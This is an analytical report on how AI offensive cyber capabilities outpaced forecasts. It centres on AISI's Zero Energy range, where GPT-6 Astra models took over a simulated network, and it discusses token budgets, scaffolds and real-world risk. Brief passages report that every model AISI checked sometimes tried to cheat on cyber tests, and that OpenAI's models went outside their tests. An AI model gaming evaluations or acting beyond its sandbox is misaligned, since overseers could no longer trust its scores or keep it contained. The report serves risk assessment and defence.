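If GPT-5.6 Sol's chance of solving each task had been 55.9%, it would have solved about 96% of the tasks within four independent attempts. It solved only about 69%, so its failures were concentrated on tasks that it could rarely or never do. Astra solved nearly all tasks within four attempts, so its improvement included tasks that the older model could rarely or never do, as well as greater reliability on those it could sometimes do.

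It is less clear whether all this amounts to Critical. Irregular concluded that offensive use of Astra could pose meaningful risk to real systems, but also found that the model's abilities did not extend to successful attacks on fully hardened targets. Both routes to Critical mention hardened systems or targets. Irregular and OpenAI may have used "hardened" differently, and a model's failure within a test's limits doesn't prove that it can't succeed with more time. Still, Irregular's results alone would not have shown that Astra reached Critical.

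The comparison shows a large and fast improvement, but it does not establish a capability surprise. Irregular gives no earlier forecast of Astra's score, and two models are too few to set a trend that a third could exceed.

### Zero Energy

AISI said in its April post that it would build networks with active monitoring, endpoint detection (software that looks for attacks on individual machines) and real-time response to intrusions. Zero Energy, the hardest network it has used so far, has some of these features. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range* (2026) describes it as more secure than The Last Ones. The most important difference is that AISI did not plant a route to the goal in Zero Energy.

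The network belongs to a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI built it with SpecterOps, a US security company, and the UK's NCSC helped review the security architecture. Help Net Security describes the network as having three separately managed parts, one each for the company's offices, its administrators and its research. Administrators work from a dedicated machine, internal traffic is signed or encrypted, and each computer runs automated protection against intruders.

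A model starts on a machine that can reach the network, but it has no account on that network. Its goal is to take control of the research department's Windows systems, which it proves by recovering the stored, scrambled form of the main administrator's password. AISI told the models the objective but gave them no hints.

A test without a planted route may be impossible to pass. According to Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido*, the NCSC reviewed the design and found no complete path to the goal. If every model had failed, AISI could not have told whether they lacked the skill or no path existed. Success is much easier to interpret because it proves that a path existed.

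AISI tested a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra between 10 and 13 November and published the results on 1 December, together with those for two older OpenAI models:

| Model | Completed runs that reached the goal | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

GPT-6 Astra also had a twelfth run, which an infrastructure problem cut short. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes, and Engadget puts its cost at about $50.

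With so few runs, the true success rates could be lower than 100%. The 95% confidence interval is 74% to 100% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 72% to 100% for GPT-6 Astra. Counting the interrupted run as a failure would reduce GPT-6 Astra's lower bound to about 62%. If GPT-5.6 Sol also had twelve attempts and failed them all, its true rate is probably below about 26%. Chance cannot plausibly explain the difference between GPT-5.6 Sol and the other two models.

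GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra both solved Zero Energy in every completed run the first time AISI used it, so the success rates can't show whether GPT-6.2 Astra is better. The models differed only in time and cost, both of which were more than 60% lower for GPT-6.2 Astra. Time also depends on how fast OpenAI's computers run each model, so the lower cost is probably the better sign of a more efficient attack.

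In its technical report, quoted by Help Net Security, AISI describes how the models formed hypotheses, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen this behaviour on its earlier networks. The test may partly explain the difference, because a network with a planted route gives a model less reason to do original research. But GPT-5.6 Sol had the same reason to do such research on Zero Energy and still failed.

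The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' British cybersecurity test*, an AFP report, quotes AISI describing the results as "a floor, not a ceiling". AISI thought better scaffolds, larger budgets or a human guiding the model could improve the results. It also called the rate of progress since April striking and saw no evidence that progress would slow.

That rate is hard to put into numbers. The comparison is between Mythos Preview on The Last Ones and the Astra models on Zero Energy, so both the model and the test changed. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities* goes further, saying the results show that the Astra models are far more capable than Mythos Preview at finding attack paths. They may well be, but AISI has not yet published results on Zero Energy for other companies' models. The comparison with GPT-5.6 Sol is better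 evidence of pace. In July it had the best result on The Last Ones, and a model released two months later solved a network that GPT-5.6 Sol could not.

Several features made Zero Energy easier than a well-run company's network, according to Help Net Security:

- No security team, human or AI, watched the network or responded to the attack.
- AISI had turned off a set of Windows protections, including one that guards stored credentials, because they did not work well in the simulation.
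- The systems lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards.
- The network was small and had no cloud services, which most organisations now use.

The test environment also lacked real users and old, neglected systems, both of which often help intruders, so it was not easier than a real network in every respect. AISI had disabled the safeguards that OpenAI applies to the public versions of the models.

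These limits affect how well the result applies to real companies, but they matter less for judging AISI's forecast, because AISI chose most of them when it designed the test. It left out a security team, for example, so it knew the models would not face one and could allow for that when it predicted how long the test would last.

### The prediction that no 2026 model would succeed

Engadget reports that AISI had predicted no model released in 2026 would solve Zero Energy. According to Diario TI, AISI expected instead that no public model would complete it in 2026. cursdeguvernare.ro's *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy”, cel mai dificil test* adds that cyber capabilities had advanced faster than AISI forecast, even though AISI had kept raising its forecasts throughout the year.

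The three outlets' reports support the claim that AISI had expected the network to remain unsolved beyond the end of the year, but they probably all rely on what AISI published or told reporters on 1 December. None of them supplies a dated record from before the test or gives a probability. AISI may have thought that a model was unlikely to solve the network in 2026, or it may have been 95% sure that none would. Both fit the reports, but the second would be a far worse mistake. AFP wrote that AISI was "caught off guard", but those are AFP's own words and don't show how confident AISI had been.

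Engadget's version of the prediction was wrong, because OpenAI released both Astra models in 2026. But under Diario TI's version, AISI could object that it had tested the models without the safeguards that the public gets. It has apparently not done so, and a forecast about what models can do should be judged with the safeguards off.

The date of the prediction would show what kind of mistake AISI made. It spent five months on the network, so it must have started by about June. If it made the prediction then, it underestimated how much models would improve over the following months. If it made the prediction in October, GPT-6 Astra had already been out for several weeks, so AISI misjudged an existing model. To avoid that mistake, it would have needed to test the model sooner rather than forecast progress better.

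AISI had reportedly considered the network safe until the end of 2026, but OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, which could solve it, in September. The forecast was therefore wrong by at least about four months, with no known upper limit. AISI presumably didn't expect a model to solve the network on 1 January 2027, so the error was probably larger. If AISI had expected the network to remain unsolved until the middle of 2027, the error would be nine or ten months.

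This remains a reported surprise by the grades used for the other cases. It is the best-supported one of the year, because the prediction named an outcome and a deadline, and AISI had little to gain from admitting it was wrong. Even a dated internal document with the test conditions would not be enough to raise it to a missed forecast, because the network AISI ran differed slightly from the one it had meant to build.

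### What the router error changes

AISI intended the models to start outside the company's protected systems and first take over some of the outward-facing machines. The misconfigured router let them skip that step, though they still had no login credentials. AISI's review had missed the fault, according to Diario TI. Mathur, in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, quotes AISI's explanation that the models had unintentionally begun "from a position of assumed compromise".

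Strictly speaking, the prediction hasn't failed, because it concerned a network with an outer stage and the Astra models solved a network that didn't have one.

The bet would still look bad, because a single success would refute the prediction that no model would succeed. Suppose that each attempt had some fixed chance of getting past the outer machines and that the models then did as well as in the actual test. With 23 completed runs, there would still have been a 91% chance of at least one success if the outer machines had stopped 90% of attempts. They would have had to stop about 97% to bring that chance down to 50%.

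This calculation treats the attempts as independent, which they may not be. If the outer machines had no flaw that the models could find, all 23 runs would have ended at the same point and AISI's prediction would have held. In Irregular's tests, Astra found a new, remotely exploitable flaw in a widely used database, which is the kind of skill the outer stage calls for. But it failed most of the Medium and Hard challenges and solved no Elite ones. The models would also have spent time and tokens on the outer stage, so the median times and costs are too low for the test as AISI designed it.

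The fault may also affect the comparison with GPT-5.6 Sol, because it is unclear from Help Net Security's account whether the older model had the same shortcut. It probably did, since the fault was in the network and AISI found it too late to remove it from the published results. In that case GPT-5.6 Sol failed even with the extra access, and the comparison is fair. If AISI instead tested it on a correctly configured version of the network, the older model faced a harder task, and part of its gap to the Astra models would be due to the misconfigured router.

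In either case, the Astra models started inside the network without a password and took control of its most protected part in every completed run. AISI had planted no route in the network, and the NCSC had reportedly found none. How the models would have done from outside is still unknown. Mathur reports that AISI will strengthen the separation between the parts of the network in the next version and test models starting from outside the network and from inside it. Comparing the two success rates will show how much difficulty the outer stage adds.

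## Why forecasts of cyber capability fall short

AISI could have been wrong about Zero Energy because models improved faster than it expected, or because an existing model was better than its earlier scores suggested. Either explanation could also apply to other capability surprises in cybersecurity.

A forecast can still be right if the test behind it understates every model equally. Suppose a tight token budget cuts every model's time horizon to a third of what it would otherwise be. The trend line is lower but just as steep, so a forecast based on it can come true if the next test uses the same budget. If the testers raise the budget, the forecast will be too low. If the budget limits newer models more than older ones, the forecast will also mislead readers, because the models' real abilities grow faster than their scores.

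Testers can separate the two causes by changing one thing at a time. If the same model scores higher with a larger budget or a better scaffold, the earlier test understated its capability. If a newer model scores higher under the same conditions, the newer model is more capable.

### What larger token budgets revealed

Testers limit an agent's tokens or turns mainly to save money, and for a long time these limits made little difference to the results. According to AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, many earlier models soon stopped making progress because they lost track of what they had done, recovered badly from failures and planned poorly.

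In early 2026, AISI and Irregular checked whether this was still true. Each ran some of its private cyber tasks on models released in November 2025 and on earlier models. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns. Both condensed the earlier parts of long runs.

Older and newer models both did better with larger token budgets, but the newer ones gained more and made good use of budgets 10 to 50 times larger than testers usually allowed. The models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only after AISI raised the limit from 10 million to 50 million tokens, so a test with the lower limit would have made those tasks look too hard for them.

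AISI found that the success rate rose by roughly the same number of percentage points each time the token budget doubled. In its example, a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens might reach 30% with 50 million, a gain of a little over five points per doubling. An attacker could easily afford the larger budget, since AISI's runs cost about $10 on average and never more than $60. The cost is a bigger problem for testers, who have to run many tasks several times each.

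The study had too few runs to measure exact success rates. AISI and Irregular also couldn't say how much of the gain came from the models and how much from the scaffolds.

AISI's larger study, published in July as *More compute, more capability*, covered hacking and several other subjects. Its technical paper, *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, reports results for ten models on 71 capture-the-flag tasks. Each model had five attempts at each task, with up to 50 million tokens per attempt. All ten models were still improving at that limit, so even these scores understate what they could do with more tokens.

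The effect of the token budget was especially clear on The Last Ones, a simulated company network that takes 32 steps to attack. AISI reports that no model finished it with a budget below 30 million tokens. A tester who stopped every run at 10 million would have recorded no completed attacks, even by models that could complete them with more tokens.

However, more tokens did not always help. AISI ran five models on this network with up to 100 million tokens, and three were still improving at the end. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had stopped making progress at a low level, and the newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview had levelled off at a high level, though it did not complete every run. More tokens alone would probably not have changed either result much.

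The July study also gives horizons for two levels of model at two budgets, which makes it possible to compare the effects of budget and model:

| 80% time horizon | 2.5 million tokens | 50 million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| One recent leading model | About 40 minutes | About 4 hours |
| Best models at the time of the study | About 2 hours | About 14 hours |

The best models' 14-hour horizon with the larger budget is 21 times the first model's 40-minute horizon with the smaller one. The larger budget accounts for a factor of six, since it raises the first model's horizon from 40 minutes to 4 hours, and better models account for the remaining factor of 3.5. For the best models, the larger budget multiplies the horizon by seven, as much as 13 months of progress would at a doubling time of 4.7 months.

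Progress also appears faster with a larger token budget. The Decoder gives a doubling time of 40 to 50 days for the trend AISI found with 50 million tokens, compared with 67 to 91 days at the lower budget.

Even the slower of these rates is faster than AISI's February estimate of 4.7 months. AISI used the same 2.5-million-token cap for both, which suggests that models also improved faster with a fixed token budget. The comparison is rough because the July trend covers a shorter period and AISI fitted it differently.

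Newer models did better partly because they could solve harder tasks and solved tasks more consistently. On the capture-the-flag tasks, they also used fewer tokens per solution. A model that needs half as many tokens can do twice as much work under the same token cap, so part of the rise in scores under a cap comes from efficiency.

Tight token budgets may also help explain why forecasters underestimated hacking but not software engineering. In the technical paper, increasing the budget for SWE-Bench Pro from its usual maximum of about 16 million tokens to 30 million raised the score by only 0.3 percentage points, so the usual budget was already enough for most of what models could do on that test. The comparison is only partial because the forecasts were for SWE-bench Verified, a different test.

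Larger token budgets can't keep raising scores at the same rate. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) compares four agent systems on four benchmarks, with budgets from 100,000 to 100 million tokens. The agents kept improving, but at the largest budgets each tenfold increase brought a smaller gain. The benchmarks were not specific to hacking. If hacking follows the same pattern, moving from small to large budgets will raise scores a lot, and further increases will raise them less.

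### What better scaffolds revealed

A large budget helps little if the scaffold prevents a model from working properly. Testers use the term "elicitation" for the work of getting a model to perform as well as it can. In 2024, two teams showed how much capability earlier tests had missed.

Glazunov and Brand (2024), of Google's security research team Project Zero, built a scaffold for vulnerability research and tested it on CyberSecEval 2, a benchmark from Meta. With the scaffold, the score on one set of memory-error tasks was 1.00 out of 1, compared with a best of 0.05 in the original CyberSecEval 2 paper. On a harder set, it was 0.76, compared with 0.24. Glazunov and Brand still thought such tools needed substantial progress before they could make a meaningful difference.

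*Hacking CTFs with Plain Agents* (Turtayev, Petrov and colleagues, 2024) tested AI agents on InterCode-CTF, a set of 100 puzzles at high-school level. Earlier teams had reported success rates of 29%, 40% and 72%. The paper excluded 15 tasks that its agents could not attempt, mostly because required websites were unavailable. The agents solved 81 of the other 85, or 95%.

The earlier teams had used other models and slightly different sets of tasks, so the results for a single model, GPT-4o, are more informative:

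| Set-up for GPT-4o | Attempts per task | Tasks solved, out of 85 |
|---|---|---|
| Basic scaffold | 1 | 26 |
| Basic scaffold | 10 | 43 |
| Improved scaffold | 5 | 79 |

The score tripled from 26 to 79 without any change in the model, so it would be wrong to attribute the rise to better models. Extra attempts explain part of the rise, but the improved scaffold solved 36 more tasks than the basic one with half as many attempts. It let the model reason before each command, make a plan, see its full history and use more tools, none of which required a new method.

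In March 2025, Palisade Research, the group behind the InterCode-CTF study, invited outsiders to work on the problem. *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation* (Petrov and Volkov, 2025) describes two competitions in which AI agents competed with human teams. For the first, the organisers chose 20 challenges, expecting one of their own agents to solve about half. That agent solved 14, and four of the seven competing agents solved 19.

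The difference between the expected 10 and the actual 14 shows that the organisers had misjudged the difficulty, though luck may have played a part. The difference between 14 and 19 shows how much the choice of agent mattered. Teams could choose both the model and the scaffold, so we can't attribute all of that second difference to scaffolds.

Strong results did not require much engineering. One team spent about 500 hours on its agent and another spent 17, and both agents solved 19 challenges. Palisade's second agent also solved 19, using Anthropic's ready-made coding tool Claude Code with instructions for this kind of puzzle.

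Petrov and Volkov write that the results wildly exceeded their initial expectations. Their target of about half the challenges gives some idea of what they expected. But the target was a design goal rather than a forecast, and they published it with the results, so the evidence that they were surprised rests on their own account.

At the first competition, Palisade's Claude Code agent tied with an agent that had taken 500 hours to build. At a harder competition a week later, Palisade's agent solved 5 of 62 challenges and the other agent solved 20. About two-thirds of the new challenges required contact with other machines, and Palisade had not designed its scaffold for that. Someone who saw only the score of 5 could easily have blamed the model rather than the scaffold.

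A model can fail a task because it doesn't use the tools it has. In Wiz Research and Irregular's *Testing AI Agents on Web Security Challenges*, one task was to find a folder that a website had left open to the public. The models had standard security tools, but they wrote their own lists of folder names to try and failed whenever the right name was missing. Wiz Research and Irregular concluded that adapting the agent to the task could improve the results.

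### Why long attacks produce jumps

When two models have the same budget and scaffold, better elicitation can't explain the difference between their scores. But a small improvement in skill can produce a large jump in score on a long attack, because the gains at each step multiply.

A small improvement in a model's success rate at each step can greatly increase how often it completes a long attack. If an attack has 32 independent steps, a model that succeeds at each step 90% of the time completes the attack in about 3% of runs. At 97% per step it completes the attack in about 38% of runs, and at 99% in about 73%.

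Steady improvement can look like a sudden breakthrough. Suppose the failure rate per step in a 32-step test halves with each new model, from 20% to 10%, 5% and then 2.5%. The chance of completing all 32 steps rises from less than 0.1% to 3%, 19% and 44%. If each model gets ten runs, the first two will probably never finish, while the third should finish about twice and the fourth about four times. A forecaster who had only the first two results would see no sign that completed runs were about to increase, unless the testers also reported how far the unfinished runs got.

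The same calculation suggests one reason time horizons might grow exponentially. A model that succeeds at each step with probability p completes half its runs when the attack has about 0.69/(1 − p) steps, if failures are rare. Halving the failure rate therefore doubles the length of attack the model can complete half the time.

Real attacks don't fit this simple calculation exactly. If all steps were equally hard and the first failure ended the run, a model's average number of completed steps would determine how often it finished. AISI published both figures for its first tests on The Last Ones:

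| Model | Average steps completed | Finished runs the calculation predicts | Actual finished runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 16 of 32 | 22% | 0 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, first version | 22 of 32 | 46% | 3 of 10 |

Both models finished less often than the calculation predicts. With only ten runs each, this could be luck, or some of the later steps could be much harder than the rest. AISI had clearer evidence of difficult points from Cooling Tower, where Mythos Preview got stuck in the office-computer part.

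A single hard step can cause an even larger jump. A model that can't do that step will never finish the task, however reliable it is at the others. If the next model can do it, the success rate may rise from zero to nearly 100%, and forecasters could not have told from the older model's average how close the next one was to succeeding.

Chance failures matter too. *AgentCyberRange* (2026), a benchmark of simulated networks, reports that agents got widely varying results from run to run and struggled with long sequences of actions after breaking in. These findings fit a mixture of hard steps and chance failures, but they don't show how much each contributes.

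Agents can also retry a step. The following figures are for a model that succeeds at each of 32 steps 70% of the time per try, notices every failure and has independent tries:

| Tries allowed per step | Chance of passing one step | Chance of completing all 32 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 0.001% |
| 2 | 91% | 5% |
| 3 | 97.3% | 42% |
| 4 | 99.2% | 77% |

Retries use tokens, so a larger token budget can have the same effect as a more reliable model. A retry is useful only if the model notices its mistake and tries something different, which probably helps explain why newer models gain more from large budgets. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) lists difficulty recovering from basic errors in longer workflows among the weaknesses of leading AI systems. A model that became better at recovering could complete far more long attacks even if its first tries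 were no better.

The table probably overstates the benefit of retries. If a model lacks the knowledge a step requires, its second try will usually fail for the same reason as its first.

### Hacking skill as a by-product

Forecasters who look only at past hacking scores may miss improvements that come from training in other skills. To attack a system, an agent has to read unfamiliar code, write programs, test its guesses and correct its mistakes, much as a software engineer does when looking for a bug. Training a model to program better may therefore also make it better at hacking, but this won't show up in hacking scores until someone tests the model.

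Bengio and colleagues attribute recent improvements to techniques that developers increasingly rely on after a model's initial training, such as refining it for specific tasks and letting it use more computing power to work towards an answer. The extra computing power led to especially large gains in mathematics, software engineering and science. A forecast based on older hacking scores would not account for such a change in methods.

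GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview have similar hacking scores, which is some evidence that hacking ability improves along with general ability. AISI had also calculated similar doubling times for software (4.2 months) and hacking (4.7 months) before Mythos Preview.

The errors in the 2025 forecasts and Mythos Preview's results in 2026 both showed that hacking scores do not simply follow software scores. A forecaster who used only software scores would have missed the difference both times.

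Pimpale and colleagues based their Cybench forecast on a broader measure of ability, general ratings of chat models, and it was still 16 points too low. Those ratings reflect which answers people prefer in a conversation, so they may be a poor guide to how well a model can carry out a long task with tools.

Developers could help separate the effects of general improvement from those of security training by publishing a model's hacking scores from before and after that training.

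### Large releases and later checkpoints

Charts show progress as a smooth line, but new models come out at irregular intervals. If horizons double every 4.7 months and four months pass between leading models, the second should have a horizon about 1.8 times as long as the first. That jump is noticeable even though it is exactly on the trend.

Irregular release timing can put individual results above or below the trend line, but it doesn't explain why forecasts are repeatedly too low. If timing were the only source of error, forecasters should overestimate about as often as they underestimate. A developer can still surprise people by releasing an unusually large improvement, especially if it has kept earlier versions private.

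A model can also improve without getting a new name, as Mythos Preview did between AISI's two tests. Later versions of the same model can significantly change AISI's estimates, as the institute itself warned. Anyone who treats a model's first test as final may therefore underestimate the version people eventually use.

AISI found that newer models did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10 to 30% of tasks, depending on the test suite. The choice of tasks can therefore greatly affect how large an advance appears on a small test.

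### Errors that make scores too high

Scores can also overstate a model's ability. If a new model's score is inflated, people may think progress has exceeded a forecast when it hasn't. If older models' scores are inflated, the improvement since then will look too small, and people may not notice when progress has exceeded the forecast.

Leaked solutions can inflate test scores. Turtayev and colleagues noticed that an agent sometimes submitted flags from unrelated tasks when it got stuck, which suggested that the model had seen some solutions in training. They asked the agent to submit flags without solving the puzzles, and it got nine right. Seven were probably easy to guess, since the agent needed only one or two turns.

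Even without those nine tasks, the best agent solved at least 72 of the remaining 76, which is still 95%. Simple recall of flags is therefore unlikely to explain the improvement, though the model could have remembered parts of other solutions. Turtayev and colleagues thought the training data probably included some of the benchmark but that the gains from better scaffolds were real.

Cheating can also inflate test scores. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model it checked sometimes tried to cheat on cyber tests. A model that cheats unnoticed gets credit for a skill it hasn't shown.

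### Which cause fits the results of 2026

Inflated scores are unlikely to be the main reason for the year's surprises. AISI reviews transcripts by hand before it publishes capability results and knows of no successful cheating in its published results. OpenAI's tests of GPT-6 Astra on recent vulnerabilities also make it unlikely that leaked solutions explain most of that model's lead.

Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were both well above AISI's earlier trend, and the evidence suggests that this was because capabilities improved faster. Both were tested with the same cap of 2.5 million tokens used for the earlier trend, so a larger budget can't explain the difference. The cap probably made their lead look smaller than it was, since newer models benefit more from extra tokens.

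Mythos Preview also performed better than Opus 4.6 on The Last Ones with the same budget, finishing three runs while Opus 4.6 finished none. But the count of finished runs exaggerates the improvement, which looks smaller in the average number of steps completed. The results can't show whether general training, security training or both produced the improvement.

The 14-hour horizon that AISI published in July is higher than the two-hour figure mainly because testing with a small budget understated what existing models could do. Anyone who had planned around the two-hour figure had underestimated those models.

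GPT-6 Astra's lead over GPT-5.6 Sol in Irregular's tests is better explained by real improvement, because Irregular tested both models on the same version of FrontierCyber. The SRE-Bench results also suggest that better reliability on familiar tasks was only part of the gain.

Zero Energy is harder to explain. If GPT-5.6 Sol had 12 attempts, its true success rate was probably below 26%, while GPT-6 Astra's was probably above 72%. If the attack consisted of many equally hard, independent steps, whatever their exact number, the failure rate per step would have had to fall by a factor of about four or more between the two models. A fourfold drop would equal two doublings of the time horizon in the two months between their releases.

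A simpler explanation is that the Astra models had a new skill. If finding a route through Zero Energy required the kind of experiments that AISI saw them carry out, models would fail every time until one could do such experiments, and that model could succeed regularly.

This explains the difference between the models but not why AISI's prediction was wrong, which depends partly on when AISI made it. The budget may also have contributed to the error. Astra's median run cost $429, about five times what AISI had quoted for a 100-million-token run with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6. Token prices differ between models, so this doesn't show how many tokens Astra used. But if AISI based its prediction on much shorter runs, part of its mistake was underestimating what a model could do with more time. Outsiders would need to know the date of the prediction and the budget AISI assumed to judge this.

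## What a higher test score says about real attacks

The Astra models' success on Zero Energy proves that they can take over a fairly well-secured network in a test. A real attack also needs somebody who wants to carry it out, a model that will help, a way into the network and enough time before the defenders react. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, estimate the harm from a type of attack by combining four factors. In its simplest form, the calculation is:

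expected yearly damage = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

Suppose 100 criminal groups each attack 10 companies a year, 5% of the attacks succeed, and each success costs the victim $200,000. The expected damage is $10 million a year. If an AI model doubles the chance of success, the damage rises to $20 million. If attacks also become cheap enough for each group to attack 30 companies, it rises to $60 million. If the companies then patch faster and bring the chance of success back to 5%, the damage falls to $30 million.

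A hacking test mainly measures skill, which affects an attack's chance of success. Murray and colleagues asked nine security experts to estimate all the factors for one type of attack, given a model's benchmark performance. The experts disagreed much more about the numbers of attackers and attempts and the damage than about the probabilities, partly because a probability can't exceed 100%. The study estimated that 2025 AI raised the expected damage in seven of nine types of attack, with language models supplying most of the estimates. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions. Their work gives good reason to expect more harm from more capable models, but nobody can yet convert a test score into an amount of damage.

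### Whether attackers still need expertise

If a model can do the skilled work, more people can carry out attacks. RAND, a US research institute, tested this twice with the same set of capture-the-flag puzzles. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) reports that the first study included novices and people with technical backgrounds, some in cybersecurity. Participants had eight hours and could use the leading models of August 2025 as chatbots. The AI help made no statistically significant difference, and participants almost never solved the harder puzzles.

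In the second study, the researchers gave the puzzles to Claude Code, an Anthropic agent that runs commands itself, using the models Sonnet and Opus 4.6. It solved each puzzle in under an hour, and solving them all cost less than $20. The researchers included no meaningful security knowledge in their prompts and stepped in only to get around programs that had stopped responding.

The first study could easily have missed a moderate benefit, so its result doesn't prove that chatbots were useless. The second study had no novice participants, so it didn't test whether anyone who can install Claude Code could now solve the puzzles. That conclusion is an inference, but the simple prompts make it plausible.

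The later study used newer models and replaced a chatbot with an agent. People who used an agent in 2025 may therefore have already had some of the improvement. Palisade Research's Claude Code agent had solved 19 of 20 puzzles in a competition that spring, with older models. RAND could separate the two effects by running an August 2025 model in Claude Code on the same puzzles.

One model also used progress that a different model had left behind on the target, which saved time and probably made the run cheaper than a fresh attack. If a company only partly cleans up after an intrusion, the next attacker's agent may likewise find and use what remains.

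RAND's results suggest that lack of skill will keep fewer people from attacking. But most people who could break into a weak network don't want to, and hacking tests don't measure how many do want to. Intrusions can also happen without a malicious person, as they did when OpenAI's models went outside their tests.

### Getting into the network

AISI's ranges start after the attacker has gained access to the network, so they leave out the first part of most attacks. ITPro's *‘AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had’* gives figures from the UK NCSC's annual report on how intruders get in. Among large organisations, 88% of incidents began in one of four ways:

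- exploiting a flaw in an application open to the public
- phishing, which means tricking someone into giving away a password or running a harmful file
- misusing a valid account
- exploiting a service meant for remote access

Tests such as FrontierCyber partly cover the first and last of these. Phishing depends on deceiving people, and an attacker can buy or steal a valid password, so a model's hacking score is a poor guide to either.

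This makes the missing first stage less reassuring. An intruder with a working account starts in a better position than the Astra models did in Zero Energy, where they had no login. In the estimates Murray and colleagues collected, initial access is also among the three attack stages where AI helps most.

### Staying undetected long enough

The evidence is weakest for networks where people are watching for intruders. Neither The Last Ones nor Zero Energy had a security team, and in Irregular's tests Astra was hardly any better than GPT-5.6 Sol at evading detection.

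An attacker only needs to stay hidden until the job is done, so a faster model has an advantage that a pass rate doesn't measure. Suppose defenders have a fixed chance each hour of detecting and stopping the attack. The table gives the chance that an attack finishes before they do so if it takes as long as GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run on Zero Energy (5.3 hours), its median run (15.4 hours) or GPT-6 Astra's median run (42.6 hours).

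| Chance per hour that defenders stop the attack | 5.3 hours | 15.4 hours | 42.6 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 90% | 73% | 42% |
| 10% | 57% | 20% | 1% |
| 30% | 15% | 0.4% | Almost 0% |

Both models succeeded in every completed run with no defenders watching. If defenders had a 10% chance per hour of stopping the attack, the newer model's median run would succeed about one time in five and the older model's about one time in 90. The real difference could be smaller, because a model that works faster may also set off more alarms per hour. A faster attack can also fit outside office hours. An attack of median length that GPT-6.2 Astra began at 6 p.m. on a Friday would end before 9:30 a.m. on Saturday.

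Sperisen and colleagues argue that testers now need ranges with active defenders, who can detect an attack and respond. They acknowledge that such tests are far more complex and expensive, and that the results depend on the defenders' skill. A model that failed against an excellent security team might still succeed against a company with two overworked administrators.

### What a surge in reported vulnerabilities means

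Evidence from outside the tests might show whether higher scores make software less safe. Epoch AI counted the high-severity and critical vulnerabilities recorded by 21 notable organisations that had used Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for giving selected partners access to the model. The count was 142% above its 2025 baseline in April 2026 and 262% above it in May. Epoch expected the figures to grow because organisations often record vulnerabilities some time after finding them.

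The flaws already existed, some of them for many years, so the rise does not mean that the software became more dangerous. In these cases, the organisations responsible for the software were looking for the flaws. Once they release a patch and their users install it, attackers can no longer exploit the flaw. An official at the UK's NCSC, quoted in Expert Insights' *Frontier AI Models Are An Opportunity For Security Teams To "Get Ahead"*, said that government teams were finding vulnerabilities that would once have taken weeks or months to find.

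The count also doesn't show how much better Mythos Preview is at finding flaws, because spending on the search rose at the same time. Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in credits for using its models. Palo Alto Networks, a security company in the programme, said the latest models had done a year's worth of penetration testing (authorised attacks to find weaknesses) in under three weeks. The company sells security products, though, and its claim covers several models, including OpenAI's.

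The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, had already checked their code with several AI tools when Mythos Preview found one more low-severity vulnerability and raised four false alarms. This suggests that the earlier tools had found most of what there was to find, but curl is among the most heavily checked programs in the world, so the result is weak evidence about neglected software.

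The security start-up AISLE claims that some small open models can recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had used to showcase Mythos Preview. Recognising a flaw that someone has already located is easier than finding it in a large program, so AISLE's claim is weaker evidence than curl's. A direct test would give an older model and Mythos Preview the same code and budget.

The best explanation for the surge is that defenders are searching much harder with somewhat better tools. That should make the software safer in the long run, but organisations that are slow to install patches may be at greater risk for a while, because attackers can study each patch to find the flaw it fixes.

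### How the UK's cyber security agency reads the results

The UK's NCSC assessed Zero Energy in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), published alongside AISI's results. According to Help Net Security, Peter Haigh wrote that it was possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some British company networks on their own, given the security practices the NCSC commonly sees.

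Haigh said the results do not prove that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation today. Infosecurity Magazine also quotes him as saying they do not show that a model could evade a capable security team. Diario TI reports his view that such attacks would be detectable, which helps only if defenders react in time.

Zero Energy was easier to attack than a well-run company's network, but Haigh noted that it may be more secure than many live networks. The test may understate the danger to a company with old servers, reused passwords and no one reading the alerts.

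A successful test is several steps away from a successful attack, as people who think the ranges overstate the danger rightly say. Mathur quotes AISI itself on the remaining barriers: the models have safeguards and monitoring, attackers must get into the network, and defenders respond. Success in 12 of 12 runs therefore doesn't imply a 100% success rate against real companies.

AISI wrote that the models' capabilities "likely exceed what we have shared", Engadget reports. It did not measure how much the models could help a skilled human attacker, who could supply a stolen password, notice when the model was stuck or decide which alarms to risk setting off.

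The two views are compatible, because a test result can be a minimum for what a model can do without being a minimum for how often real attacks succeed. The case for serious concern is already strong for small, poorly monitored networks, but there is no comparable test of whether attacks would succeed against networks with good security teams. The NCSC's judgement about British companies carries some weight because it rests on experience of real networks, but the NCSC has not estimated what share of companies is at risk.

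### AI in actual attacks

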